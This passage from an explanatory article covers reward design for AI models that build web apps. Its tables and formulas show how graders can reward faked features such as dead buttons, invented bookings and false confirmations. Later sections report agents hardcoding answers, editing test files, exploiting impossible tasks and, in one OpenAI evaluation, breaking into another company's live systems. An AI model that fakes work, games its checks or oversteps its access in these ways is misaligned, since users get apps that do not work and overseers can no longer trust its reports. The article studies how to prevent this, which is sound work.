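Even so, the share of websites that passed interactive checks rose from 1.59% to 29.21%, and the share that opened without errors rose from 30.56% to 95.89%. An earlier stage, in which the model copied 600 examples by GPT-4.1, had already raised the interactive pass rate to 20.08%. The visual reward probably helped with the rest of that gain by favouring complete pages that ran.

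The trained model had the highest visual score of the 16 models compared, 3.94, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.90. But Claude's websites passed the interactive checks 57.72% of the time, almost twice as often as the trained model's. The trained model also had an advantage on the visual score because GPT-4o did the scoring in both training and evaluation.

Tsai and colleagues did include clicks in the reward. It weights appearance at 0.6, interaction at 0.3 and automatic code analysis at 0.1. For the interaction score, a program lists the buttons and fields on the page, a vision model suggests what to do with them, and a browser carries out the suggestions. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or the program can observe a change in the page.

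Their experiments with single reward signals support combining them. A model trained only on appearance wrote attractive pages that often didn't work, while one trained only on interaction wrote plain pages that worked better. When weight was moved from appearance to interaction, the share of pages on which every suggested action succeeded rose from about 28% to 37%. On the full benchmark, a small Qwen model scored 26.08% before reinforcement learning, 38.79% with the appearance reward and 41.80% with all the signals.

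None of the three groups counted faked features. The next table is an inference from how each reward works, applied to the booking app:

| Fake | *ReLook* | *WebGen-R1* | *WebUIProof* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" button without a handler | Can score well, unless the judge notices it in the code | Can score well, because nothing clicks it | Loses interaction points but keeps those for appearance |
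| "Booking confirmed" with no request sent | Can score well, unless the judge notices it in the code | Can score well | Can score well, because new text counts as success |
| A list of invented bookings | Can score well, unless the judge objects to the data | Can score well | Can score well |
| Bookings kept only in one browser | Can score well | Can score well | Can score well, because no second user looks for them |

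Hardcoded server replies and fake payments matter less here, because these models mainly wrote front ends. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, for example, the fixed template already contained the server-side code. A reward for full applications would also have to cover the server.

Some details of these grading methods could make a fake page score higher than an honest one, though nobody has tested this. Li and colleagues block outside network requests for safety, so a weather page that calls a real service would have no temperature to show, while one with an invented temperature would look complete. Under Jiang and colleagues' reward, a page loses 0.1 points if it logs a failed connection but not if it hides the failure. Tsai and colleagues count an action as failed when error words appear, so a page that displays "Error: calendar unavailable" could lose points that it would earn by showing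 three invented time slots.

A grader can reverse these incentives by supplying a working test service for most runs and cutting the connection in a few. In those few runs, the page should earn points for showing the error.

### When a weighted score prefers the fake

Adding a check for stored data to the reward doesn't help if the check carries too little weight. In an invented example, a grader scores two attempts at the booking app from 0 to 1 on appearance, interface and stored data, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One attempt is a fake that looks perfect but saves nothing, and the other saves data but has a plain page and a few interface faults.

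| | Appearance | Interface | Stored data | Weighted score | Score if stored data must pass first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Honest app | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The fake app gets the higher weighted score, so training on that score would encourage more apps like it. If an app has to pass the storage check before anything else counts, the fake scores zero and the honest app scores higher.

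A larger weight would also reverse the order. Let $w$ be the weight of stored data, with the rest divided equally between appearance and the interface, and let $a$ be the honest app's average on those two. The honest app beats the perfect-looking fake when:

$$w > \frac{1-a}{2-a}$$

For the app in the table, $a$ is 0.65 and the weight has to exceed 0.26. If the honest app averages 0.3, the weight has to exceed 0.41. Models write poor pages early in training, so a weight that works at the end may be too low at the start. Any weight above 0.5 is enough, provided the honest app passes the storage check completely.

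If every attempt at a task is a fake, the best-looking one gets the highest score and training reinforces it, even when the storage check has a large weight. Making the check compulsory gives every fake a score of zero, so training reinforces none of them.

### The cost of a compulsory check

If every attempt scores zero, the model learns nothing from the task. Jiang and colleagues had their model write 16 websites for each request, and the training method reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When all 16 have the same score, none is above average, so none is reinforced.

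Suppose a model stores bookings correctly in 1 of every 100 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is:

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

About 85% of the groups would produce no useful signal, but someone would still have to pay to build and test every app in them. If the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, 81% of the groups would contain at least one success.

Sparse rewards were still a concern in the page experiments, even though the compulsory checks were easier. In Li and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the pages were valid at the start of training and about 80% by the end. To help the model through the early stage, they instructed it in every request to write code that a browser could display.

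Showing the model good examples before reinforcement learning can make a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, only 26.82% of the resulting websites opened without errors, slightly fewer than before training. When they showed the model 600 good examples first, 95.89% did.

The same approach might work for stored data, though these experiments didn't cover it. The model could first study apps with working databases, then practise in a template where the database is already connected, starting with requests to save a single record. The developer could make the storage check compulsory once the model passes it in perhaps one attempt in ten.

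A compulsory check also has to be accurate, because one false failure removes the whole reward. It should apply only when the request calls for storage, and a grader should repeat a failed check before giving zero. The random booking name described earlier makes it harder for the agent to write code that only works for the check.

### Giving agents an honest way out

Even under strict checks, an agent has a reason to fake a feature if it lacks the credentials to make it work. If a booking app must email a receipt and the agent has no mail account, it can earn the points only with a fake that fools the grader.

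Recent incidents suggest that agents respond badly to tasks they cannot complete. Gomez describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which agents faced with tasks that were impossible as configured looked for workarounds and eventually broke into another company's live systems. Tasks that no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the agents' discussions with each other. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. Gomez also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found cheating in every model it tested for cyber capabilities, and *ImpossibleBench*, in which leading models exploited deliberately impossible coding tasks up to 76% of the time.

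These figures make it more plausible that an agent without a key will look for a way around the problem, but they don't measure how often features are fake, because none of these agents was building an app for a customer.

Gomez tested whether an official way to report defective tests would help. The tests in her nine problems rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data, so a correct program could fail. Some agents had a tool for reporting the defect to an independent authority, some had a written policy that prohibited hardcoded answers and changes to the test files, and some had both. In each condition, each of the eight models tried every problem five times, for a total of 360 runs.

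| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against cheating in its instructions | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

The reporting tool reduced cheating by more than a third, and the policy reduced it further. The two together worked best for every model and brought the rate to zero for six of the eight. The remaining 19 cases all came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither, so a developer can't assume either measure alone will help a particular model.

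The agents solved 50.6% of the problems without either measure and 52.5% with both, a difference well within chance, so they weren't simply reporting a defect and giving up. The cost per run didn't change noticeably. Gomez checked solutions with separate programs because the defective tests couldn't show which were correct.

The result has limits for anyone who builds apps. Nine puzzles are a small sample, and the study left out six models that cheated too rarely at the start, so 23.6% isn't typical of models in general. The combination prevented hardcoded answers better than it prevented edits to test files, which made up 15 of the 19 remaining cases. That is mildly encouraging, because faked features are more like hardcoded answers than like edited tests. But no agent in the study had to tell a customer that a feature, such as receipts, didn't work.

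An app builder could try a similar tool for reporting missing keys and services, and a rule against faking them. This requires no retraining. As with any unfinished feature, the report should go to the user and appear in the app.

A training reward can support the same behaviour. OpenAI has proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The size of the reward matters. Suppose a working receipt feature earns 1 point, a fake earns 1 point if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, and an honest report earns $r$. If the grader catches a share $p$ of the fakes, reporting pays better than faking when:

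$$r > 1-p$$

If a grader catches 70% of fakes, an honest report has to earn more than 0.3 points. It should also earn less than the working feature, or agents will have no reason to build anything difficult. A weak grader leaves little room between these limits. If it catches only 10% of fakes, the report has to earn more than 0.9 points, almost as much as the working feature.

Agents could also learn to report problems that don't exist. The grader can prevent this for keys and services by checking each report against what it supplied. An agent that received a working mail key but reports having none should get no points for the report.
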